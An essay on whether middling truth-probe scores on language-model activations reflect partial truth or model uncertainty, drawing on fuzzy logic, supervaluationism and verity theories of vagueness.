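# Degrees of truth and degrees of belief in the scores of truth probes

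## Two reasons for a middling score on a truth probe

A truth probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, so that it separates true statements from false ones. Given a new statement, the probe produces a number between 0 (false) and 1 (true). The appeal is that one can look for signs of what a model takes to be true without relying on what it writes, which is useful because models sometimes produce falsehoods although they apparently have the right information. Scores close to 0 or 1 are fairly easy to interpret. Scores in the middle are harder, as two sentences about the same person show:

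- "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall."
- "Ann is over 180 cm."

A probe might give both sentences a score of 0.5. The sentence about being tall already includes Ann's height, but 178 cm is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, so measuring her again would not help. The sentence about 180 cm has a definite answer, which a tape measure would supply, but it leaves out Ann's height and the model may have no way to know it. So the first score could reflect a claim that is only partly true, and the second could reflect the model's uncertainty.

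### From activations to a score

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called activations, several thousand of them in a large model. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) worked with LLaMA-2, a family of models from Meta, and read the activations at the full stop ending each statement. They chose that position because copying its activations from a prompt with a true statement into one with a false statement made the model more likely to label the false statement "TRUE".

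One can treat such a list of numbers as coordinates, so that each statement becomes a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. To picture this in two dimensions, suppose the points for true statements gather on the right of a sheet of paper and the points for false ones on the left. A linear truth probe is then an arrow across the sheet from the false side to the true side, and a statement's projection is how far along the arrow its point lies. Projections can be any size, positive or negative, so researchers pass them through an S-shaped function (a sigmoid) to get a probe score between 0 and 1. Large negative projections end up near 0, large positive ones near 1, and a projection of zero becomes exactly 0.5.

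Geometrically, a score of 0.5 means that a point lies on the boundary between the two sides. "Partly true" and "unsure" are both interpretations of that position, and the usual training data give little reason to prefer either. Marks and Tegmark deliberately used simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to understand, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" (false) and "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" (true). Each statement had one of two labels, true or false. No statement in such a dataset is half true, and few should leave the model unsure, so the labels define the two ends of the scale but not the middle.

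### Credence and degree of truth

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainty that the claim is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Philosophers usually require credences to obey the rules of probability, so someone with credence 0.7 that it will rain should have credence 0.3 that it will not. Because credences belong to a thinker, two people can have different credences in the same claim, and either can change theirs when new evidence comes in. Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs in any full sense. Here, "the model's credence" means only how strongly the model's internal information supports a claim.

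A degree of truth is how far a claim is true, given all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives the standard scale, with 0 for total falsity, 1 for total truth and the numbers in between for partial truth. If "Ann is tall" is true to degree 0.5, that depends on Ann's height and the meaning of "tall", and it would be so even if nobody had ever thought about her. Not every theory allows truth to have degrees. If it does have them, they are a different quantity from degrees of belief, even when the numbers are the same. Cintula, Fermüller and Noguera (2021), in *Notes to Fuzzy Logic*, rule out interpreting the degrees of truth in fuzzy logic as probabilities or degrees of belief, because degrees of truth combine differently in compound statements.

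Which reason applies depends partly on how the claim is worded. A crisp claim is either true or false, with no borderline cases. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings" with "Mary has many siblings". Counting Mary's siblings settles whether there are 11, but someone who has counted them may still be unsure whether the total is "many".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* (2002) reports wide agreement that a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. In a borderline case, the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows the relevant facts. Varzi (2003), in *Vagueness*, gives the example of "bald". Picasso clearly was bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but some people fall in between, and our concept of baldness specifies no exact number of hairs that would decide whether they are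 bald.

People also call a case "borderline" when they merely lack a good way of finding out. From across a street, it may be hard to tell whether Ann is taller than 180 cm, but a tape measure would settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such cases as borderline only relative to one means of settling them. It distinguishes them from absolute borderline cases, where the question is impossible to answer, such as what the maximum height of a short man is. From here on, "borderline" refers only to absolute borderline cases, and doubts that a better instrument would remove are a matter of credence.

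### Three sorts of partly true claim

If "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" is partly true, that is because "tall" has no fixed boundary. Égré treats the word as meaning "whose height exceeds *t*", with the threshold *t* left open. In his illustration, *t* follows a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A person of 180 cm has a 50% chance of exceeding the threshold, and Ann has a chance of about 34%. Her height is known exactly, so the middling number comes entirely from the word. But the number is still a probability, so vagueness can itself look like uncertainty about where the threshold lies, rather than about Ann. This is one reason why the two readings of a probe score are so hard to distinguish.

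Other claims are true of some members of a group and false of the rest. Suppose three of the five patients in a trial plainly improved and the other two plainly did not. "All the patients improved" is false and "most of the patients improved" is true, but "the patients improved" is neither clearly true nor clearly false. Križ's *Homogeneity, Trivalence, and Embedded Questions* gives a parallel example, "Mr. Benfleet published the books", which is true if he published all of them, false if he published none, and neither if he published some but not all.

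Linguists have mostly not used degrees of truth, such as 0.6 for three patients out of five, to explain claims like "the patients improved". *Homogeneity in (non)monotonic contexts* (2024) compares three other accounts, which explain the effect by what a speaker implies, by a cognitive bias, or by a gap between true and false. Its experiments on plural sentences favour a version of the gap account. A gap is a missing truth value and has no number, so a probe score of 0.6 on "the patients improved" would not obviously be right, even if it matched the share of patients who improved.

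Approximations are partly true in another way. In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher Austin asked whether "France is hexagonal" is true or false. He suggested that the statement is good enough for a top-ranking general but not for a geographer, and concluded that it is "a rough description; it is not a true or a false one".

This differs from vagueness, at least if "hexagonal" is meant in its geometrical sense. A hexagon has six straight sides and no real coastline is straight, so France is clearly not a hexagon, rather than a borderline case of one. It is still close enough to a hexagon for some purposes. Similarly, if Ann measures 178 cm, "Ann is 180 cm" is close enough for describing her to a friend but not for ordering a made-to-measure suit.

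A model could have every relevant fact about Ann, the trial or the French coast and still produce a middling score on any of these statements. The reasons would differ, and a test that works for one sort of statement may fail for another. The discussion below is mostly about vague claims because the main theories of degrees of truth were made for them.

### Crisp or vague, fact known or fact missing

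A claim can be vague or precise whether or not the model has the relevant fact, which gives four combinations. Claims about Ann's height illustrate all four.

| | Fact known (height given) | Fact missing (height not given) |
|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | "Ann, who is 178 cm, is over 180 cm." | "Ann is over 180 cm." |
| **Vague** | "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall." | "Ann is tall." |

"Ann, who is 178 cm, is over 180 cm" is false, and a careful reader can see that. It is a useful control because neither degrees of truth nor degrees of belief give a reason for a middling score, so if a probe returns 0.5, either the probe is faulty or the model has failed to compare two numbers. "Ann is over 180 cm" is also either true or false, but a reader who doesn't know her height should have an intermediate credence in it. "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" gives her height, so any intermediate value has to come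 from the vagueness of "tall". "Ann is tall" combines uncertainty about her height with the vagueness of "tall". Égré says that judging a sentence of this form, "Safia is tall", typically involves uncertainty about both Safia's height and the threshold for "tall".

Whether 178 cm counts as "tall" depends on the comparison group. Among women in most countries, 178 cm is well above average, and a model might reasonably score the claim close to 1. Among adults in general, it is a better candidate for a borderline case, so the example should specify that group. Otherwise, the model may be unsure which group the speaker means, and the example would involve a missing fact, which it was meant to exclude.

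Leaving out Ann's height does not necessarily produce a credence of 0.5 that she is over 180 cm. The name "Ann" suggests a woman, and few women are that tall, so a well-informed credence would be much lower. An experimenter who wants a credence of 0.5 has to supply background information, for instance that Ann plays on a volleyball team in which half the players are over 180 cm.

Whether a fact counts as missing also depends on the model, not the experimenter. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A person can check a map and label this false, but Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data. This makes it hard to be certain which column of the table a statement about a real city belongs in. An invented Ann avoids much of this difficulty, because the experimenter decides whether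 the text includes her height.

### Why the reading matters

A middling probe score may measure a degree of truth, a degree of belief (credence), or neither. Reading the score as the model's confidence assumes that it measures credence. In three of the four cells, this assumption can do little harm or can even be roughly right, but it leads to odd decisions about "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall". A system that withholds claims with middling scores would treat this one as though the model lacked information, or would have the model look up a height that is already in the sentence. It would be more sensible to report the 178 cm and let the reader decide whether Ann is tall.

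The opposite mistake, reading uncertainty as partial truth, may be more dangerous. If a model has hardly any information on a drug, a probe might give a score of 0.5 to the statement that the drug is indicated for a certain disease. Someone who makes this mistake could conclude that the drug is somewhat suitable, when the score reflects only the model's lack of information.

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) read probe outputs as degrees of belief. They train a probe that divides probability among three classes: True, False and Neither. They treat the True share as the probability that the model assigns to a statement. They count the statement as one of the model's beliefs if True has the largest share, and they count the model as suspending belief if Neither does.

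Dies and colleagues describe word definitions, one of their three test domains, as comparatively ambiguous. The dataset, which comes from Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, labels "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay" as true. Both are small arrangements of flowers, but people usually wear a corsage and carry a nosegay, so the two words are arguably only near-synonyms. A model with complete knowledge of both words might then produce a middling True share because "synonym" applies only loosely, and the method would record a weak belief.

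The same doubt applies to their measure of stability, which is built on these numbers. It is the share of other statements, among those the model does not disbelieve, that can be added as a premise without pushing a belief below its threshold. The typical model averaged 0.88 on city locations and 0.74 on word definitions. Vagueness could explain some of that difference, but probably not all low values, since medical indications, which call for specialist facts, averaged even lower, at 0.71.

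Adding a third class does not remove the problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who designed the three-class probe, classify a statement as "neither" when it and its negation both lack sufficient support. Both sentences about Ann at the start seem to fit that definition, one because her height is missing and the other because "tall" is vague.

A middling score may also measure neither degree. It may reflect a weak probe, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out, or the format of the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies a probe trained on plain statements to text in a chat format. It finds that the change of format shifts the scores but leaves the probe's direction intact, so it reports differences between scores rather than the scores themselves. It also warns that its probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is instead of belief. If a chat format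 alone can move a statement towards or away from 0.5, a single middling score is very weak evidence about Ann, or about what the model has worked out about her.

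## Degrees of truth in fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic is the best-known theory in which truth comes in degrees. It grew out of an engineer's work on classes without sharp boundaries.

### Membership functions

Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, pointed out that tall men do not form a set in the usual mathematical sense, because no precise criterion determines who belongs. He proposed that things can belong to a class to a degree. A membership function gives each object a number from 0 (not a member) to 1 (full member). For the class of numbers "much greater than 1", Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called a function like this precise but subjective.

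For "tall", the function has to turn a height into a degree. A simple one for adults in general is 0 up to 168 cm, 1 from 188 cm upwards, and a straight line in between:

degree of "tall" = (height in cm − 168) ÷ 20

A person of 173 cm is then tall to degree 0.25, Ann to degree 0.5 and a person of 183 cm to degree 0.75. The endpoints are illustrative, and moving them would change the degrees in between. "Over 180 cm" also has a membership function, but it jumps from 0 to 1 at 180 cm, so Ann is over 180 cm to degree 0.

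Zadeh was mainly interested in classes of objects, and mentioned only in a footnote that degrees of membership could be interpreted as truth values. On this interpretation, if Ann belongs to the class of tall people to degree 0.5, then "Ann is tall" is true to degree 0.5. Machina (1976), in *Truth, Belief, and Vagueness*, built a logic on this interpretation, which he credits to Zadeh and the mathematician Goguen.

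### Rules for compound statements

Machina uses four rules to calculate the degree of truth of a compound statement. In the examples, Ann is tall to degree 0.5 and Ben, who is 183 cm, is tall to degree 0.75.

| Statement | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| not A | 1 minus the degree of A | "Ben is not tall": 0.25 |
| A and B | the smaller of the two degrees | "Ann is tall and Ben is tall": 0.5 |
| A or B | the larger of the two degrees | "Ann is tall or Ben is tall": 0.75 |
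| if A, then B | 1 if B is at least as true as A; otherwise 1 minus the difference | "If Ben is tall, then Ann is tall": 0.75 |

The first three match Zadeh's rules for combining fuzzy sets. The last comes from the logician Łukasiewicz, and it measures how much truth is lost in going from A to B. Machina considered a simpler rule, which treats "if A, then B" as "not A, or B". Under that rule, "If Ann is tall, then Ann is tall" would be only half true, because "Ann is tall" and "Ann is not tall" both have degree 0.5. Under Łukasiewicz's rule, it is completely true.

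These rules are truth-functional, meaning that the degree of a compound depends only on the degrees of its parts. So "Ann is tall and Ann is not tall" is true to degree 0.5, and so is "Ann is tall or Ann is not tall". Machina accepts both results. He thinks a borderline case both fits and fails to fit the description to some extent, in the same respect and at the same time. Many critics reject these and other results for logically linked borderline claims, and the philosopher Nicholas Smith (2017) tries to refute their objection in *Undead argument*.

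### Why the degrees do not measure doubt

On Machina's view, someone who knew every relevant fact should still give "Ann is tall" a degree of 0.5. Measuring Ann will settle a bet on whether she is over 180 cm, but if Machina is right, no future discovery will settle a bet on whether a person of 178 cm is tall.

Machina's example is a gardener, Horatio, who soaks a flower bed, throws young petunias on top of the soil and leaves them. We know exactly what Horatio did, but "Horatio planted petunias" is neither simply true nor simply false. Machina says that Horatio succeeded to some degree and failed to some degree, which is different from failing but coming close. He treats "All crows are black" as plainly false because some crows are not black, even though people might call it nearly true. Degrees of this kind would therefore not measure how closely "France is hexagonal" approximates the truth.

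Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. The probability that two fair coins both land heads is 0.25, but two unrelated half-true claims joined by "and" are still half true. Machina agrees that truth-functional rules would be wrong for degrees of certainty. For example, if we merely did not know whether Horatio had planted the petunias, "he did and he didn't" would be plainly false. Łukasiewicz seems to have interpreted his truth values as probabilities, which Machina thinks could not have worked.

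In *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, MacFarlane argues that "It is true that Harry is bald" should have the same degree of truth as "Harry is bald". If that degree is 0.5, calling the claim true is exactly as correct as calling it false. MacFarlane is replying to the philosopher Schiffer, who objected that degree theories treat "half true" as a third verdict that excludes both "true" and "false". If Harry is a borderline case, this would make it definitely wrong to say "It is true that Harry is bald", although in practice people feel pulled both ways. MacFarlane's view would explain that pull. By this reasoning, someone who had to label "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" as true or false for a probe's training data would be half right either way.

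### The sorites paradox

The sorites paradox uses a series of tiny steps to get from an obvious truth to an obvious falsehood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* gives one version with a long list of "if" premises and another that replaces the list with a single general premise. With heights, the list looks like this:

- A person of 188 cm is tall.
- If a person of 188 cm is tall, then a person of 187.8 cm is tall.
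- If a person of 187.8 cm is tall, then a person of 187.6 cm is tall.
- And so on, for 100 steps of 2 mm each.
- Therefore, a person of 168 cm is tall.

In classical logic, where every statement is either true or false, anyone who accepts all the premises has to accept the conclusion. In fuzzy logic, the "if" premises are not quite true. With the membership function above, losing 2 mm lowers the degree of "tall" by 0.01, so each of these premises is true to degree 0.99.

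Machina works out how much truth each inference preserves. If A is true to degree *a* and "if A, then B" is true to degree *c*, then B must be true to at least degree *a* + *c* − 1. Applying this repeatedly gives:

| "If" premises used | Height | Minimum degree of "tall" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 188.0 cm | 1 |
| 1 | 187.8 cm | 1 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.99 |
| 2 | 187.6 cm | 0.99 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.98 |
| 50 | 178.0 cm | 0.50 |
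| 100 | 168.0 cm | 0 |

The conclusion is completely false, although no premise has a degree below 0.99. In Machina's example, which uses baldness, each extra hair lowers the degree of truth by perhaps a hundred-thousandth, so the conclusion's guaranteed degree of truth reaches zero after about 100,000 steps. He thinks the argument is persuasive because people easily mistake an almost completely true premise for a completely true one, and because using such a premise once or twice does very little harm.

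The solution is less convincing if we reword the premise as "It never happens that one person is tall and another person, 2 mm shorter, is not." It is true to degree 0.5 that Ann is tall, and true to degree 0.51 that someone of 177.8 cm is not, so "Ann is tall and the other person is not" is true to degree 0.5. The premise is therefore only half true. Machina welcomes this, because he finds the sorites much less plausible when worded this way. But many people would find it just as hard to believe that 2 mm could separate the tall from the not tall, and the solution can't explain the premise's appeal by calling it almost completely true when it is only half true.

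A related advantage of fuzzy logic, according to MacFarlane, is that we can say a person with 50 million dollars is rich and a person with one dollar is not, without having to say that at some point a single dollar makes the difference. In classical logic, the first two claims entail this sharp boundary. In fuzzy logic, deriving a contradiction from a claim shows that the claim is not completely true, but not that its negation is completely true, so the proof of a sharp boundary fails.

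### Vagueness as closeness

Degrees of truth are useful for describing borderline cases, but Smith (2008) argues in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth* that an accurate theory of vagueness has to include them. His argument starts from a definition that Williams (2011) explains in *Nicholas JJ Smith*, a critical discussion of the book. By this definition, a word is vague if, whenever two things are very similar in the respects that matter for that word, applying it to each of them gives statements that are very similar in truth. "Tall" is vague because only height matters, and a difference of 2 mm changes the degree of truth by at most 0.01. "Over 180 cm" is not vague, because 179.9 cm and 180.1 cm are very similar heights, but the claim is false for the first and true for the second.

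In a line of people whose heights fall from 188 cm to 168 cm in steps of 2 mm, the first person is tall and the last is not. If every statement is simply true or false, "this person is tall" must switch from true to false between two neighbours who differ by only 2 mm, so "tall" would not satisfy the definition. Adding one middle value replaces that jump with two smaller ones, which are still too abrupt. With many degrees, truth can decline gradually. So if vagueness is this kind of closeness, vague statements need degrees of truth.

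Smith can also explain why the sorites is tempting. Fermüller (2010), in his review *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, contrasts closeness with tolerance, a stronger principle on which very similar cases are *equally* true. Of the two, only tolerance leads to the paradox. Smith suggests that people who accept closeness often act as if they accepted tolerance.

The argument depends heavily on the definition. Fermüller notes that it may seem to beg the question against epistemicists, who hold that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot know. He defends Smith by saying that the definition is the core of a larger theory, which we should compare as a whole with its rivals. That seems fair, but it means the definition can't show by itself that truth has degrees.

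Some vague words may also fail to satisfy Smith's definition of vagueness. *Three Objections to Smith on Vagueness* (Weatherson, 2004), a reply to an earlier statement of the definition, describes someone waiting for a friend who has agreed to meet for lunch shortly after midday. "Late" is vague here, but because people pay attention to the quarter-hour marks on a clock, the degree of truth of "He's late" could easily jump from 0.6 to 0.8 at exactly quarter past. Smith allows a word to be vague over only part of its range, but this doesn't obviously help, because the jump is in the middle of the borderline cases.

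Williams thinks Smith makes a strong case that degree theory is a stable and attractive position, but he doesn't accept that it is correct. He doubts Smith's claim that fuzzy degrees show vagueness to be a feature of the world, since they might only reflect how we use words. His main complaint is about compound statements. He finds it implausible that some contradictions deserve an intermediate degree of belief. He also observes that very little of Smith's case depends on the rules for compounds, so one could keep the degree of 0.5 for "Ann is tall" and replace the rule for "and". If a truth probe's scores for compound sentences broke the minimum rule, that would count against reading the scores as fuzzy degrees, but the score for "Ann is tall" might still measure a degree of truth of another kind.

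### Is an exact degree arbitrary?

According to Fermüller, philosophers had almost universally rejected fuzzy theories of vagueness by the time Smith's book came out. A common complaint is that the numbers are too precise. We understand what "Peter is a rather nice guy" means, but it would be very hard to defend the view that it means he is nice to degree 0.873. *The problem of artificial precision in theories of vagueness* (2013) argues that any theory with degrees of truth between 0 and 1 faces this problem.

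Ann's degree of 0.5 depends on the membership function chosen for "tall". If the scale ran from 170 cm to 190 cm instead, her degree would be 0.4. If we treated Égré's bell curve of possible thresholds as a membership function, it would be about 0.34. It is hard to see what fact about Ann or about English would make one of these numbers the correct one.

Machina admits that he doesn't know how anyone could be confident of an exact degree of truth, but he denies that the choice is completely arbitrary. Researchers could find out roughly when people start to hesitate over whether a man is bald, and then choose degrees that fit the pattern. He adds that the order of the degrees matters for logic, but their exact values rarely do.

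The order matters, and any sensible function for "tall" would put Ben above Ann, but the rest of the theory needs more than order. Suppose we squared everyone's degree of tallness. People would stay in the same order, but "Ann is tall" would drop from 0.5 to 0.25 and "Ann is not tall" would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The sorites solution also depends on the size of the differences, because it requires each step to lose only a little truth.

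Smith replies by giving up the idea of a single correct value. On his view, which he calls fuzzy plurivaluationism, a vague language has many acceptable fuzzy interpretations, and none of them is uniquely correct. For example, the scale for "tall" might start at 165, 168 or 170 cm and cover 20 cm in each case. Ann's degree would then be 0.65, 0.5 or 0.4. On all three scales, she is a borderline case, Ben's degree is noticeably higher than hers, and a 2 mm difference in height changes the degree very little.

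This is a better answer, but it leaves open which interpretations are acceptable. Smith argues that "acceptable interpretation" is not itself vague, although it may not have a unique meaning either. Williams doubts that this removes the difficulty, because textbook theories of meaning use ordinary vague words to describe what words mean. If Smith is right, there is no exact score that a truth probe should give to "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall". Scores of 0.45 and 0.6 could both be reasonable, and checking whether the scores rise smoothly with height would be more informative than checking any single score.

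### What could someone do with a degree of 0.6?

Bayesian statisticians, who use probabilities to represent degrees of belief, have the more basic objection that it is unclear what anyone can infer from a degree of truth. Lawry (2014), in *Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases*, discusses critics including Lindley and Cheeseman and illustrates their worry with a robbery witness who tells a police officer that "the suspect is short" is true to degree 0.6.

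The usual answer for probabilities comes from de Finetti, who connected them to betting. If you have a credence of 0.6 in a claim, you should consider 60 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true. If your credences break the rules of probability, someone can offer you a set of bets that you would accept but that would lose you money whatever happened. Lindley concluded that probability is the only satisfactory way to describe uncertainty. Cheeseman thought that probability could also deal with vagueness, by treating vagueness as uncertainty about the exact definition of a word such as "short".

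One reply is that fuzzy degrees are not meant to describe uncertainty. The witness might have seen the suspect standing next to a height chart, in which case the officer can infer something about the suspect's height from the degree. If the officer knows that the witness's scale for "tall" runs from 168 cm to 188 cm, a degree of 0.6 means a height of 180 cm. If the scale has the same width but might also start at 165 cm or 170 cm, the height could be 177 cm or 182 cm. The degree therefore gives information about height rather than probability, and the officer needs some idea of the witness's scale to interpret it.

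This leaves open how strongly to believe the claim. Smith says that someone who knows a claim is true to degree 0.6 should have a credence of 0.6 in it. Williams notes that, on another possible theory, they should instead be disposed to judge it true 60% of the time and false the rest.

Lawry tries to meet the betting standard directly. He draws on work by Paris, who showed that the result of the betting argument depends on when statements count as true. The argument leads to ordinary probabilities if every statement is either true or false, but Lawry also allows borderline statements. In his example model of "short", anyone whose height falls between two thresholds is a borderline case. A witness who called such a person short in court would not be clearly right, but would not be committing perjury either.

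Lawry then allows for uncertainty about where such thresholds are. He defines a statement's degree of truth as the average of the probability that it is clearly true and the probability that it is not clearly false. Suppose there is a 20% chance that Ann counts as clearly tall, and no chance that she counts as clearly not tall. The two probabilities are 0.2 and 1, so "Ann is tall" has a degree of truth of 0.6. Lawry proves that these degrees follow the minimum and maximum rules when the only uncertainty is about how vague the language is.

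This gives 0.6 a meaning in terms of bets, but it also makes the number depend on uncertainty again. Someone who knew Ann's height and the exact thresholds could only arrive at 0, 0.5 or 1. On Lawry's account, then, a degree of 0.6 always includes some doubt about the meaning of "tall", while on Machina's account a degree of 0.6 is possible even when nothing is in doubt.

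## Supervaluationism and ways of drawing the line

Fuzzy logic calculates the degree of truth of "Ann is tall and Ann is not tall" from the degrees of its two halves and gets 0.5. Supervaluationism instead considers every place where someone could draw the line for "tall". Wherever the line goes, Ann is on only one side of it, so the sentence is simply false.

Fine (1975) gave one of the best-known statements of supervaluationism in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*. He traced the idea to Henryk Mehlberg's 1958 book *The Reach of Science*.

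### Truth on every precisification

Fine treats vagueness as missing meaning. One of his examples is an invented word, "nice", for whole numbers. Numbers above 15 are nice and numbers below 13 are not, but the definition leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. Someone could complete the definition by deciding those three cases without changing the others. A precisification of a vague word is an admissible completion that gives it a sharp boundary.

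Suppose there are ten admissible lines for "tall", at 169 cm, 171 cm and so on up to 187 cm, and a person is tall if they are above the line. The real number is surely much larger, but ten are easy to count. On Fine's account, a vague statement is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every precisification, and otherwise neither. "Tall" is therefore true of someone who is 190 cm and false of someone who is 165 cm. Ann, at 178 cm, is above five of the lines and below five, so "Ann is tall" falls into a truth-value gap, meaning it is neither true nor false.

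Truth-value gaps can have causes other than vagueness, such as a name that refers to nothing. According to Fine, a gap comes from vagueness if we could close it by adding to a word's meaning without changing what it already means. So the gap that some linguists find in "the patients improved" need not come from vagueness.

"Ann is tall or Ann is not tall" is true on Fine's account because it is true on all ten lines, although neither half is. The first half is true only on the five lines from 169 cm to 177 cm, and the second half only on the five from 179 cm to 187 cm.

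### Borderline claims with logical links

Fine's main argument against truth-functional theories uses a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" repeats a borderline claim, so it is neither true nor false. Both sentences join two borderline claims with "and", but they differ in status. A rule based only on the status of the two halves must therefore give the wrong result for at least one of the sentences.

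Suppose the blob is also borderline small. "The blob is pink and small" is then neither true nor false, because some ways of drawing the lines make the blob both and others don't. No way of drawing them makes it both pink and red, so "The blob is pink and red" is false. Fine calls links like the one between "pink" and "red" penumbral connections. They can also hold within a single word, as when Herbert's counting as bald means that a man with fewer hairs does too.

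MacFarlane adapts an example from the philosopher Rosanna Keefe in which the linked sentences both use the word "tall". He uses it against a theory of partial belief that borrows the rules of fuzzy logic, but the arithmetic is the same for degrees of truth. Tek is taller than Tim, and both are borderline cases. "Tek is tall" has degree 0.5 and "Tim is tall" has degree 0.4. On the earlier scale for "tall", Tek would be 178 cm and Tim 176 cm.

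Under the fuzzy rules, "Tek is not tall" has degree 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Tim is tall and Tek is not" has the smaller of the degrees 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.4, and so does "Tim and Tek are both tall". The rules therefore make "the shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" exactly as true as "both men are tall", which is very hard to believe.

Tek is above five of the ten lines and Tim is above four. Only the line at 177 cm separates them, with Tek on the tall side.

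| Statement | Fuzzy rules | Share of the ten lines |
|---|---|---|
| Tek is tall | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tim is tall | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tim and Tek are both tall | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tim is tall and Tek is not | 0.4 | 0 |
| Tek is tall and Tim is not | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Tek is tall or Tek is not tall | 0.5 | 1 |

The two methods agree on the simple claims and disagree on most of the compound ones. Fuzzy logic partly captures the link between the simple claims, because Łukasiewicz's rule makes "If Tim is tall, then Tek is tall" completely true. But fuzzy logic also makes "Tim is tall and Tek is not", the one situation that would refute this sentence, true to degree 0.4.

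### How degrees return

The last column of the table contains degrees, but Fine's theory has none. In his theory, "Tek is tall" and "Tim is tall" have the same status. He doubted that degrees between 0 and 1 make much sense for words like "chair" and "game", which are vague in several dimensions at once. He also objected that such a scale cannot express that someone is a *clear* borderline case.

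Other philosophers did measure the precisifications. Lewis (1970), in *General Semantics*, imagines that the only vague words are "cool" and "warm", and that each precisification is a boundary temperature between them. He supposes a measure that gives each set of boundaries a weight, with a total weight of 1. A statement's degree of truth is the weight of the set of boundaries on which it is true. If there are finitely many precisifications with equal weights, its degree of truth is the share of them on which it is true.

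Lewis points out that these degrees are not truth-functional. If something is lukewarm, "it is cool" and "it is warm" may both be true to degree 0.5. "It is cool or it is cool" is then true to degree 0.5, but "it is cool or it is warm" is true to degree 1.

Hans Kamp developed a similar theory of adjectives at about the same time. His model includes a partial model, the ways of completing it and a probability measure, according to the entry *Kamp (1975): Two Theories about Adjectives* in Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistics.

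Lewis and Kamp also use precisifications to explain comparisons, and *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* describes Kamp's analysis as conceptually identical to Lewis's. For Lewis, one thing is cooler than another if it counts as cool on every boundary on which the other does, and on some further boundaries too. By the same reasoning, Tek is taller than Tim because he is above every line that Tim is above, plus the one at 177 cm. This works less well for clear cases. A player of 205 cm is taller than a player of 200 cm, but both are above all ten lines. Lewis noticed the same problem when comparing stars. His analysis implies that either the sun is not cooler than Sirius or the sun is in some sense cool, and he did not know which to accept.

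Edgington (1997), in *Vagueness by degrees*, also uses degrees of this kind, which she calls verities. Decock and Douven (2017) explain that a verity is a degree of closeness to clear truth, and that Edgington's solution to the sorites paradox depends on verities having the same form as probabilities. This gives a different rule for "and". We multiply the verity of the first claim by the verity of the second *on the supposition that the first is true*. "Tim is tall" has a verity of 0.4. If we suppose that Tim counts as tall, then Tek must count as tall too, so "Tek is not tall" has a verity of 0 on that supposition. The verity of "Tim is tall and Tek is not" is 0.4 × 0 = 0.

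Verities also handle the reworded sorites premise, "It is not the case that Ann is tall and someone 2 mm shorter is not", better than the fuzzy rules, which make it only about half true. If the admissible lines are spread evenly between 168 cm and 188 cm, only 1% of them fall in the 2 mm between the two people's heights, so the premise has a verity of 0.99.

A series from 188 cm to 168 cm needs 100 premises of this kind, each of which falls short of clear truth by 0.01. On Edgington's account, the conclusion of a valid argument can fall short by as much as the sum of its premises' shortfalls. That sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the conclusion can be clearly false although each premise is almost clearly true.

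But if we combine the premises into one general claim, that no two neighbours in the series differ in whether they are tall, it has a verity of 0, because every line falls between some pair of neighbours. Fine also calls the general premise false. He thinks it is tempting partly because the cutoff is in a different place on each precisification, so no particular pair of neighbours refutes it.

The same pattern occurs with beliefs. An author may be confident of each sentence in a book and still be almost sure that the book contains a mistake. This is the preface paradox. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, compares it with the sorites paradox and asks whether using degrees of belief for the preface supports using degrees of truth for the sorites.

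### The same rules as credences

A measure over precisifications obeys the rules of probability, just as credences are supposed to. No statement has a degree below 0, a statement true on every precisification has degree 1, and if two statements cannot both be true, the degree of "one or the other" is the sum of their degrees.

This does not turn the degrees into beliefs. If forest covers 30% of a country, the shares of land with and without forest add up to 1, even if everyone knows where the forest is. We know both Tek's and Tim's heights, and a supervaluationist does not think that one of the ten lines is the right one.

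A credence in "Ann is over 180 cm" depends on the different heights Ann might have, with the line fixed at 180 cm, while the degree of truth of "Ann, who is 178 cm, is tall" depends on the different places the line could be drawn, with her height fixed. Égré's bell curve of thresholds, which gave Ann about 0.34, fits either interpretation. For an epistemicist, the curve can only describe our uncertainty about the one correct threshold, but for Lewis it could be a measure over equally legitimate thresholds, which would make 0.34 a degree of truth.

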